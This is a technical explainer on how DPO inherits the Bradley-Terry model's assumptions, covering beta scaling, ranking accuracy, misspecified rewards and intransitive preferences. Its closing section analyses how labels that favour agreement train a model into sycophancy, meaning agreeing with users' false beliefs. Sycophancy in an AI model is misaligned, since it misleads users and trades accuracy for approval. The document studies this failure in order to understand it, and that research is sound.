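# How Direct Preference Optimisation Inherits the Flaws of the Bradley-Terry Model: Sycophancy, Intransitive Preferences and Label Noise

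## The Bradley-Terry model and how DPO uses it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt, two answers and a label for which answer is better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to score answers, then train the language model by trial and error to write answers that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented DPO, which needs no separate reward model or trial and error, as a simpler route to the same goal.

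DPO is now a common stage in training openly documented models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline at the Allen Institute for AI that runs from supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers) through DPO to reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) puts DPO after reinforcement learning instead, and reports that the DPO stage raised the average benchmark score from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller of two Swiss models and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. *Limite 1B* (November 2026) also describes a short DPO run on a small model. OpenAI sells DPO as a service, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini. DPO seems to be rarer at the frontier. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert calls it a path to a solid model but not to the best one, and thinks most labs have the engineers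 to use a method that can produce better results.

DPO removes RLHF's separate reward model and reinforcement learning step but keeps its statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer one hidden score and uses the gap between two scores to determine how often one answer beats the other. Three defects in preference data cause problems for this assumption. Labels can favour answers that agree with the user over accurate ones, which teaches a model sycophancy; *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage. Preferences can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Finally, some labels differ from the preference the annotator was meant to express, but DPO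 trains on them in the same way as the rest.

### Where the comparisons come from

Developers collect comparisons because people usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a very good one. Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure in which a model trained with supervised fine-tuning writes two answers to each prompt and human labellers choose between them. Their dialogue experiments used an existing Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two replies and a human's choice between them.

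Much of today's preference data involves no human choice. For the static dataset behind the larger Apertus model, Xu and colleagues had 24 language models answer the prompts. Another model then scored every answer from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The best-scoring answer to a prompt became the winner and the worst-scoring one the loser, which gave 245,898 pairs. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used no judge. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote every winner and a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote every loser. They expected the larger model to write better answers, so the preference labels record which model wrote each answer.

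DPO treats all of these the same way. Its input is a list of triples, each containing a prompt $x$, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$.

### One score per answer

The model that turns such triples into scores is much older than language models. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper by Zermelo on rating chess players; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Give each competitor a positive strength $s$. Then the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

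$$p(i \succ j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

For language models it is more convenient to work with the logarithm of the strength, which plays the part of a reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The same formula then reads

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Turned round, the formula equates the score gap with the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. An answer that wins 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1 and sits $\log 1.5 = 0.405$ above its rival. Only gaps count: adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves every probability as it was.

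Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, or equivalently minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset.

This formula rests on four assumptions. The most important is that one number per answer is enough. That number has to combine accuracy, tone and length, and it stays the same whichever answer it is compared with. It follows that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C with odds of $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, or 69% of the time. Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1955 argument by Good for the converse, that requiring odds to multiply gives the Bradley-Terry model, so the model and the multiplication rule are equivalent. Under this model, a handful of noisy votes can still form a cycle by chance, but long-run majorities never can.

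The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that a sigmoid converts score gaps into probabilities. The main alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, takes its curve from the normal distribution. Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar, so the choice matters little in the middle of the range. Near certainty, however, small increases in win probability require large increases in the score gap. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% win rate widens the gap by 2.3, as much as going from 50% to 91%, and a 100% win rate requires an infinite gap. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, centre their criticism of DPO on this behaviour.

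The model also assumes that everyone shares one set of preferences. Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as an average over annotators, so 60% may mean that every annotator is unsure and picks A 60% of the time, or that 60% of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B. The formula treats these cases the same. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists disagreement among annotators and circular preferences as the ways the model's assumptions fail.

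Pooling labels from different annotators can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when each annotator fits it. Suppose half the annotators fit the model exactly, preferring A to B 95% of the time and B to C 95% of the time, while the other half choose at random between every pair, which also fits the model. In the pooled labels, A beats B 72.5% of the time and B beats C 72.5% of the time. From those two rates, the model predicts that A beats C 87% of the time, but in the pooled labels it does so only 75% of the time.

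Last, the labels must be independent given the scores, like separate tosses of weighted coins. A single judge that consistently prefers long answers violates this assumption. A thousand of its labels count as a thousand separate pieces of evidence about quality, even though the same preference may have biased all of them toward longer answers.

### From scores to a policy

A set of scores does not yet write anything. In RLHF the next step is to find a policy $\pi$, meaning a language model seen as a probability distribution over answers, that earns high reward without straying far from a frozen starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

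$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ over answers sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and because a policy trained without it could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

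This problem has an exact solution. Write the divergence out inside the average, divide by $-\beta$ and turn the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would itself be a Kullback-Leibler divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values do not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by that sum,

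$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

repairs this, and costs only a term $-\log Z(x)$ that does not depend on $\pi$. A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the repaired denominator:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales. Nobody can do this directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (word pieces) and answers of 100 tokens, the sum has $10^{500}$ terms. RLHF avoids computing $Z(x)$ by using reinforcement learning.

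Rafailov and colleagues got round it with algebra. Take logarithms of the solution and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\big(\log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards carry the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi_\theta$ that is in training leaves each answer with this score:

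$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Its name is the implicit reward, and an answer earns it by virtue of how far training has raised or lowered its probability. Fitting these scores to the labels as before gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, which is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) describe the DPO objective as the Bradley-Terry likelihood after a change of variables. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO as logistic prediction of which answer wins, with the margin as the predictor. If Bradley-Terry fits the preferences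 exactly, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy.

For each pair, the DPO gradient pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. When training starts from the reference policy, every margin is zero, so every pair gets half the maximum weight. The weight is close to zero for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin and largest for pairs that it ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting necessary because a version without it degenerated into repeating single words.

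### Two answers and a 60% majority

Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, A and B, and 60% of a very large number of labels favour A. At a margin of 0.405 in favour of A, the labels for A raise the margin with weight $0.6 \times \sigma(-0.405) = 0.6 \times 0.4$, and the labels for B lower it with weight $0.4 \times \sigma(0.405) = 0.4 \times 0.6$. These weights are equal, so training settles at this margin, which is the log-odds of the vote, $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

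The margin is β times the change in the log-odds of writing A rather than B, so the log-odds must rise by $0.405/\beta$. At β = 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, the rise is 4.05, which multiplies the odds of A to B by $e^{4.05} = 1.5^{10}$, about 58. If the reference policy wrote the two answers equally often, the trained policy writes A 98% of the time.

The other values of β that Rafailov and colleagues tried give very different policies from the same vote:

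| β | Odds of A to B multiply by | Probability of A, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.08 | 52% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% |

If β = 1 and the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the trained policy chooses each as often as the labellers did. With a smaller β, it chooses the majority's preference more often than they did. This is partly intended. Rafailov and colleagues remark that a model should learn about a misconception that half of people hold without asserting it half of the time. But the exponent amplifies whichever response most labels favour, so if the misconception wins 60% of the comparisons, the policy ends up asserting it.

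The reference policy still matters because DPO multiplies its odds. If the reference policy wrote B fifty times as often as A, a factor of 58 in A's favour leaves A only just ahead. For any number of answers, Holliday and colleagues give the optimal probability of each as proportional to its reference probability times its Bradley-Terry strength to the power $1/\beta$.

Values of β are not always comparable across papers. Xu and colleagues set β to 25 in one DPO run and 0.1 in another, and Ettinger and colleagues set it to 5. The large values are used with a loss that divides each answer's log-probability by its length. For 250-token answers, a β of 25 in that loss is equivalent to about 0.1 in the original loss. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* reports the reciprocal of β, so larger numbers there mean stronger pressure from the preferences.

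### Why real training stops short

The factor of 58 applies to the population optimum, the policy that minimises the loss given unlimited labels and a model that can set every probability separately. Real training meets neither condition and does not reach this optimum.

Most datasets have one label per pair, so each pair looks unanimous even if people would disagree about it. Azar and colleagues give the case of an answer that 80% of people would prefer. With three labels, there is a 51% chance that all of them favour that answer. If they do, no finite margin minimises the loss on those labels, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The policy that would minimise it gives the losing answer zero probability at any β. The best-fitting scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the answers into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A pair with a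 single label cannot meet this condition, but Holliday and colleagues found that 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of comparisons in OpenAI's CoVal dataset do.

So something other than β has to stop the run, usually the training schedule. Xu and colleagues train on their pairs in a single pass. Ettinger and colleagues do too, and they tune the size of the dataset because they saw better results when they stopped early. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the penalty for leaving the reference policy only at the optimum and doesn't constrain the policy before it gets there.

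β also affects the speed of travel. Since it multiplies the gradient, *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) observes, lowering it under plain gradient descent amounts to lowering the learning rate. Halving β thus doubles the distance to the optimum, measured in log-odds, and halves the initial step. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as the AdamW that Xu and colleagues used, should blunt this effect. Even so, a run at β = 0.05 will not in practice multiply anyone's odds by 3,325, and the table is better read as showing how hard the labels pull than where a given model ends up.

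The other idealisation is that the model can set each probability separately. A real network shares its parameters among all answers, so a step that favours A over B also shifts the probability of answers that no annotator compared. Holliday and colleagues deliberately ignore this to isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. Sharing helps in some ways, since it lets thousands of similar pairs with one label each act like one pair with many labels. But it also makes DPO's results depend on details of the network that the derivation leaves out. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes running the standard recipe on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The loss converged, but the model scored worse on benchmarks than before DPO. The same recipe had not caused this problem on a conventional network, and DPO produced gains only after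 the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the sub-networks.

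## What the change of variables keeps and what it changes

If a model can set the probability of every answer separately, the minimum of the DPO loss has an exact formula, even when the labels violate the Bradley-Terry model.

Holliday and colleagues derive it by giving each answer a strength that depends on the policy:

$$u(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

This is the exponential of the implicit reward, so training with DPO amounts to fitting these strengths under the Bradley-Terry model.

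Suppose the best-fitting strengths are $s(y)$. Doubling all of them changes nothing, because only their ratios matter, but a policy's probabilities must sum to one, and only one multiple of the strengths meets that requirement. This leaves a single optimal policy:

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,s(y)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\,s(y')^{1/\beta}}$$

DPO takes the score the Bradley-Terry model would fit to an answer, divides it by β, exponentiates it and multiplies the answer's reference probability by the result. It does this even when the score is too high because annotators enjoyed being agreed with.

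The strengths are finite as long as every group of answers has at least one win over the rest. In that case, a 1957 theorem by Ford, which Holliday and colleagues build on, shows that the strengths predict the same total number of wins for each answer as the labels contain, though the predictions for individual pairs need not match the labels. For example, the mixed group of annotators from the previous section prefers A to B 72.5% of the time, B to C 72.5% and A to C 75%. With equally many labels for each pair, the best-fitting scores put neighbouring answers 0.71 apart and predict 67%, 67% and 80%. Each prediction is off by more than five percentage points, but the total for each answer is correct. If A and B start with equal probabilities, DPO at β = 0.1 turns the gap between their scores into odds of about 1,200 to 1 in favour of A.

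Holliday and colleagues also checked the formula against trained models. They used real sets of human rankings, each covering four answers, and trained Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral-Nemo. For each set on which the formula predicted a noticeable change, they trained a separate adapter (a small group of extra weights) with DPO at β = 0.1. The resulting probabilities were close to the predicted ones. However, the researchers had chosen the training settings partly by how well pilot runs matched the formula, so the experiment shows that DPO can reach this optimum, but not whether an ordinary run does. When they trained one adapter on 154 sets together, the match got worse, especially where the formula predicted large changes.

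### The worse answer can stay more likely

Only those 154 of the 1,320 sets qualified for Qwen2.5. On the rest, the optimal policy was nearly the same as the reference policy, even at this low β, because language models give whole answers extremely unequal probabilities. For one prompt, Qwen2.5 split its probability among the four answers as 96%, 4%, seven in a million and 1.6 in ten billion. At β = 0.1, about 90% of annotators would have to prefer the least likely answer to the most likely one for the optimal policy to give the two answers equal probability.

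DPO scores an answer by its probability relative to the reference policy, so the higher-scoring answer in a pair can still be the less likely one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* using ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. DPO is more often evaluated by reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, which can be 100% even when ranking accuracy is zero.

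Suppose the reference policy makes the worse answer $e^c$ times as likely as the better one. The optimal policy reverses the order only if the majority for the better answer exceeds $\sigma(\beta c)$. Chen and colleagues also prove that, during training, the order reverses exactly when the loss on that pair falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Since the loss on every pair starts at 0.69, the table shows how far it has to fall at β = 0.1:

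| $c$ | Reference odds for the worse answer | Majority needed at the optimum | Loss at which the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 52.5% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 47 | 3 × 10²⁰ to 1 | 99.1% | 0.009 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

A difference in length is enough to produce the lower rows, absurd as they look. If each token has a probability of about 0.6, 100 extra tokens lower an answer's log-probability by about 51. Chen and colleagues note that preferred answers are usually longer, which puts them at a disadvantage when ranking accuracy is measured on whole answers.

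On one validation set, four tuned models from 2023 and 2024, in the Llama 2, Tulu 2, Zephyr and Gemma families, gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs. Adjusting for length raised this to 53% to 54%. For typical values of β, the optimum of the training objective would have ranked over 90% of the pairs correctly before the adjustment, although this estimate treats unanimous agreement among raters as evidence of a nearly certain preference.

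Chen and colleagues then ran DPO themselves on Anthropic's dialogue data. In a run with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, training had reversed the order of fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. Most of the fall in the loss came from growing margins on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

It isn't clear that developers should want more reversals. Early in the Pythia run, ranking accuracy rose along with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margins too much damages the writing ability a model acquired in pretraining. They use ranking accuracy to study training but don't recommend it as a measure of quality.

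### Whether the equivalence with RLHF is conditional

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same behaviour. They argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the RLHF-optimal policy makes every preferred answer more likely than its rival. Their starting point is the optimal policy's log-ratio for a pair:

$$\log\pi^*(y_w|x) - \log\pi^*(y_l|x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)\big)$$

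If the reference policy favours the worse answer strongly enough, the right-hand side is negative, and the optimal policy also favours the worse answer. Yang and colleagues write that in this case the two methods optimise "fundamentally different objectives".

The equation is correct, but it also holds for DPO. With unlimited labels that fit the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's margin equals the reward gap, so the right-hand side is the same, whatever its sign. If 60% of people prefer A and the reference policy writes B 1,000 times as often, then at β = 0.1 DPO leaves B about 17 times as likely as A, and so does RLHF with a perfect reward model. Chen and colleagues already derived this shared optimum in 2024. Yang and colleagues write DPO's optimum in the same form when they compare it with their own method, and concede in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO works regardless of the sign.

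Their proof that the objectives differ treats the labels incorrectly. It starts from the RLHF optimum, makes the preferred answer slightly more likely and shows that the DPO loss falls, but it counts only the labels that favour that answer. If 40% of labels favour the other one, the loss on those labels rises, and at the RLHF optimum the two effects cancel. If every label favours the same answer, the loss does keep falling as the margin grows without limit, but this happens for any reference policy, including one that satisfies their condition. These unbounded margins are a real difference between DPO's loss and the RLHF objective, but they come from unanimous labels and do not depend on the sign of the log-ratio.

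So the algebra holds, but a policy trained with DPO may not prefer the answers people prefer. A low DPO loss shows only that the policy favours the better answers over the worse ones more than the reference model does. RLHF with the same reward and β offers no stronger guarantee.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure depends on the scale of the rewards. The average reward correction in their data was 0.20, which at this β means an average reward gap of 0.02, or a win rate of 50.5% under the Bradley-Terry model. Because the corrections are so small, the 45.5% is close to the share of pairs in which the reference model gave the preferred answer the lower probability. Larger reward gaps would lower the figure, but it would still not be negligible, because the reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 47.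 If these log-ratios are roughly normally distributed, nearly a quarter of pairs would violate the condition even if every preferred answer won 95% of the time.

A poor reference policy also does harm in practice. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the rejected answers from a fifth of the dataset, then ran DPO on the remaining data with the result as the reference policy. The trained model won 17.2% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers. Their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), reached 27.6% from the same starting point. CPO requires a larger margin before the loss on a pair becomes small, and the required margin is larger still where the reference policy gives both answers a low probability. With an undamaged reference policy, CPO's advantage was much smaller, at 26.6% against 25.1% for DPO in a separate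 evaluation with a different judge.

The printed formula for that extra margin contains one divided by the probability of a whole answer. For an answer of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, that term is about 10⁴⁴, so the experiments presumably used a rescaled version. CPO also lacks DPO's exact correspondence with the Bradley-Terry fit. It pushes the policy towards the labelled winner more strongly than the vote justifies, which helps if the reference policy is wrong but makes things worse if the label is wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CPO may amplify biases in the data.

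### Rewards that the policy cannot represent

DPO and RLHF give different results once the model can no longer set every probability separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies this case. It assumes unlimited labels from annotators whose preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so any failure must come from DPO itself.

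RLHF stores its scores in a separate reward model, so the policy's limitations don't restrict them. In DPO the scores are log-probability ratios of the policy, and a policy that can produce only certain combinations of probabilities can express only certain combinations of scores. If the true reward isn't among them, DPO picks the closest combination it can express. Gopalan and colleagues prove that "closest" here means the smallest total of

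$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(y\succ y')\,\|\,\hat p(y\succ y')\big)$$

where $p^*$ is the true win rate, $\hat p$ is the win rate that the policy's scores imply, $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two and $n$ is the number of labels for the pair. A pair with more labels therefore has more influence on the compromise. If the policy could express the true reward, these counts would make no difference, because every term could be zero at once.

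Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and produces A, B and C with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and $1$. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and no value of θ makes both more likely than C. Training starts from θ = 0, where all three are equally likely.

Suppose nearly all the labels compare A with C. A wins 73% of these comparisons, and DPO matches that rate by raising θ. This pushes down B, the best answer, although hardly any label said anything against it. If most labels compare A with B instead, DPO lowers θ, and B gains. At β = 1 the results are as follows:

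| Method | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly A–C labels | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, mostly A–B labels | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

The same annotators with the same preferences can thus make the policy better or worse than before training, depending on which pairs they saw. RLHF can't lower the average reward in this way if its reward model has learned the true rewards. That is a generous assumption, since the reward model is also a neural network with limits.

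Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset to each answer's score. The offsets can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, so fitting the labels no longer distorts the policy. For small changes to the policy, the direction in which RLHF moves the parameters depends on the reward only through the average, over the reference policy's answers, of the reward times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Two reward functions with the same average therefore lead to the same policy, and AuxDPO restricts the offsets to combinations that leave this average unchanged.

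In the example, this restriction makes A and B share an offset, while C can have any offset. The scores can now match all three win rates at once, and AuxDPO ends at the 1.20 row of the table regardless of which pairs dominate the labels. It still falls short of RLHF's 1.42 because the theory behind it is accurate only for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference.

In practice, AuxDPO gives each answer in the dataset its own offset and replaces the strict restriction with a penalty. This step has weaker support than the theory, because when a model has many more parameters than the dataset has answers, the answers' gradients can all be linearly independent. In that case, only offsets of zero satisfy the restriction exactly, so any benefit would depend on how loosely the penalty enforces it.

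The measured benefit was still large. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. Chat preferences contain little of the knowledge that MMLU-Pro tests, so a change in how the model answers questions probably explains much of this gain. The comparison included two other variants of DPO but not RLHF, so it doesn't show whether AuxDPO did better because it got closer to the RLHF policy.

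No language model has enough parameters to set the probability of every possible answer independently. But a language model has far more parameters than a preference dataset has pairs, and it can usually fit those pairs if trained for long enough. The limitation should therefore matter most for answers that no annotator compared.

### Scores for answers outside the data

Both RLHF and DPO have to extend their scores to new answers. In RLHF, the reward model's scores for new answers directly steer the policy during training. Standard DPO never scores a new answer during training, but its implicit reward, β times the change in log-probability, still has a value for every possible answer. If that value is too high for a bad answer to a new prompt, the policy has already become more likely to write that answer.

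Lin and colleagues (2024), whose work Yang and colleagues cite, found that DPO's implicit reward generalised significantly worse than an explicit reward model when the test data differed from the training data. One possible reason is that the implicit reward's scores must also serve as a policy for writing text. In the three-answer example, B got a score from labels about A and C because the policy tied the probabilities together. An explicit reward model trained on the same labels would also have to guess B's score, but its scores would not have to define a policy.

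Gopalan and colleagues also found a large drop outside the training data, though their experiments include no explicit reward model for comparison. They measured ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2, a collection of better and worse answers. Training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on part of that collection raised accuracy on the rest by 56% relative to the starting model, while training on UltraFeedback raised it by 14%. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B gained 55% when trained on RewardBench 2 and lost 8% when trained on UltraFeedback. AuxDPO also did worse after training on UltraFeedback but kept more of its gains, 32% for Llama and 18% for Qwen.

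These percentages describe the policy's own ranking of answers, whereas Lin and colleagues studied the implicit reward. The two can disagree when the reference policy strongly favours one answer, so a weak implicit reward doesn't by itself determine the rate of bad answers. Chen and colleagues see their results as a reason to use stronger reference policies and versions of DPO that collect new labels on the current policy's answers. These labels would reduce the need to extrapolate, because they cover what the model has started to write. They would still carry the annotators' biases, which the Bradley-Terry fit would pass on to the policy.

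## How labels that favour agreement become a sycophantic policy

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. One answer confirms the guess and another explains that muscle can't become fat. If annotators choose the confirming answer too often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives it the higher score, and training makes it more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens and how large the effect is. The paper covers RLHF with a separate reward model, but the optimal policy it analyses has the same formula as DPO's.

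### From votes to scores

Their analysis starts with an agreement indicator $A(x,y)$, which is 1 if answer $y$ agrees with the stance in prompt $x$ and 0 otherwise. The user may state the stance outright or imply it, for example by asking why experts lie about climate change. $A$ does not depend on whether the stance is true, so agreement counts as sycophancy only on prompts with a false stance. A policy's sycophancy is the average value of $A$ for its answers to such prompts.

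On these prompts, call the answers with $A=1$ agreeing and the others correcting. What matters is how annotators vote on mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind. Shapira and colleagues measure the bias in these votes by the average log-odds with which agreeing answers win:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is a random agreeing answer from the reference policy and $y_0$ a random correcting one. The matching quantity for scores is the mean reward gap:

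$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\big[r(x,y_1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[r(x,y_0)\big]$$

If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for every pair equal its score gap, so the two averages are the same and $B(x) = \Delta(x)$. When the agreeing response gets 60% of the votes on every mixed pair, both are 0.405.

This bias favours whatever the user believes. $B$ can be positive on prompts from both sides of a dispute, so a dataset with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users can still teach a model to agree with all of them.

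### From scores to behaviour

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's answers. The average of any property $g$ under the optimal policy is therefore $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Subtracting the reference policy's own average leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

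Training makes a property more common exactly when the answers that have it tend to get larger multipliers. With $g = A$ this becomes a statement about sycophancy, and because $A$ takes only two values it simplifies further. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy agrees, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. Then the change in the rate of agreement is

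$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

An equivalent and handier form is that training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $m_1/m_0$.

When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference and $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$. The change is then about $p(1-p)\,\Delta(x)/\beta$, so it has the same sign as the mean reward gap and the bias in the votes.

### Why a majority for agreement doesn't settle it

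Sycophancy can fall even when most votes favour agreement, because $B$ averages log-odds and one lopsided loss can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth gives dangerous advice and loses 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed comparisons, yet $B$ is $0.9 \times 0.405 - 0.1 \times 4.595 = -0.09$, so a policy under weak optimisation pressure agrees slightly less than before. Shapira and colleagues prove that a case like this exists for any majority short of unanimity.

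This exception matters little at the values of β that developers commonly use. At those values, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ comes almost entirely from the highest-scoring answers in each group, so the dangerous answers barely affect it. In the example, β = 0.1 raises the odds of agreeing 52-fold, and the odds fall only if β is above about 10.

Strong pressure can also favour correction, as another of their constructions shows. Every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0 and the remaining corrections score 5. Agreement wins 66% of mixed comparisons and its mean score is 0.5 higher, so weak pressure (a high β) increases sycophancy. Below a β of about 3.3, however, the few excellent corrections outweigh this advantage, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy almost never agrees. At a low β, then, the average vote matters less than whether the answers annotators like best agree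 with the user or correct them.

If the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, $B$ and $\Delta$ can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues give an example with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d. Answer b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time and c beats b 64% of the time, which is a cycle. The bias in the votes is +0.32, but the best-fitting scores put agreement behind by 0.07. They also prove a limit on how far the two can come apart:

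$$\Delta(x) \ge B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

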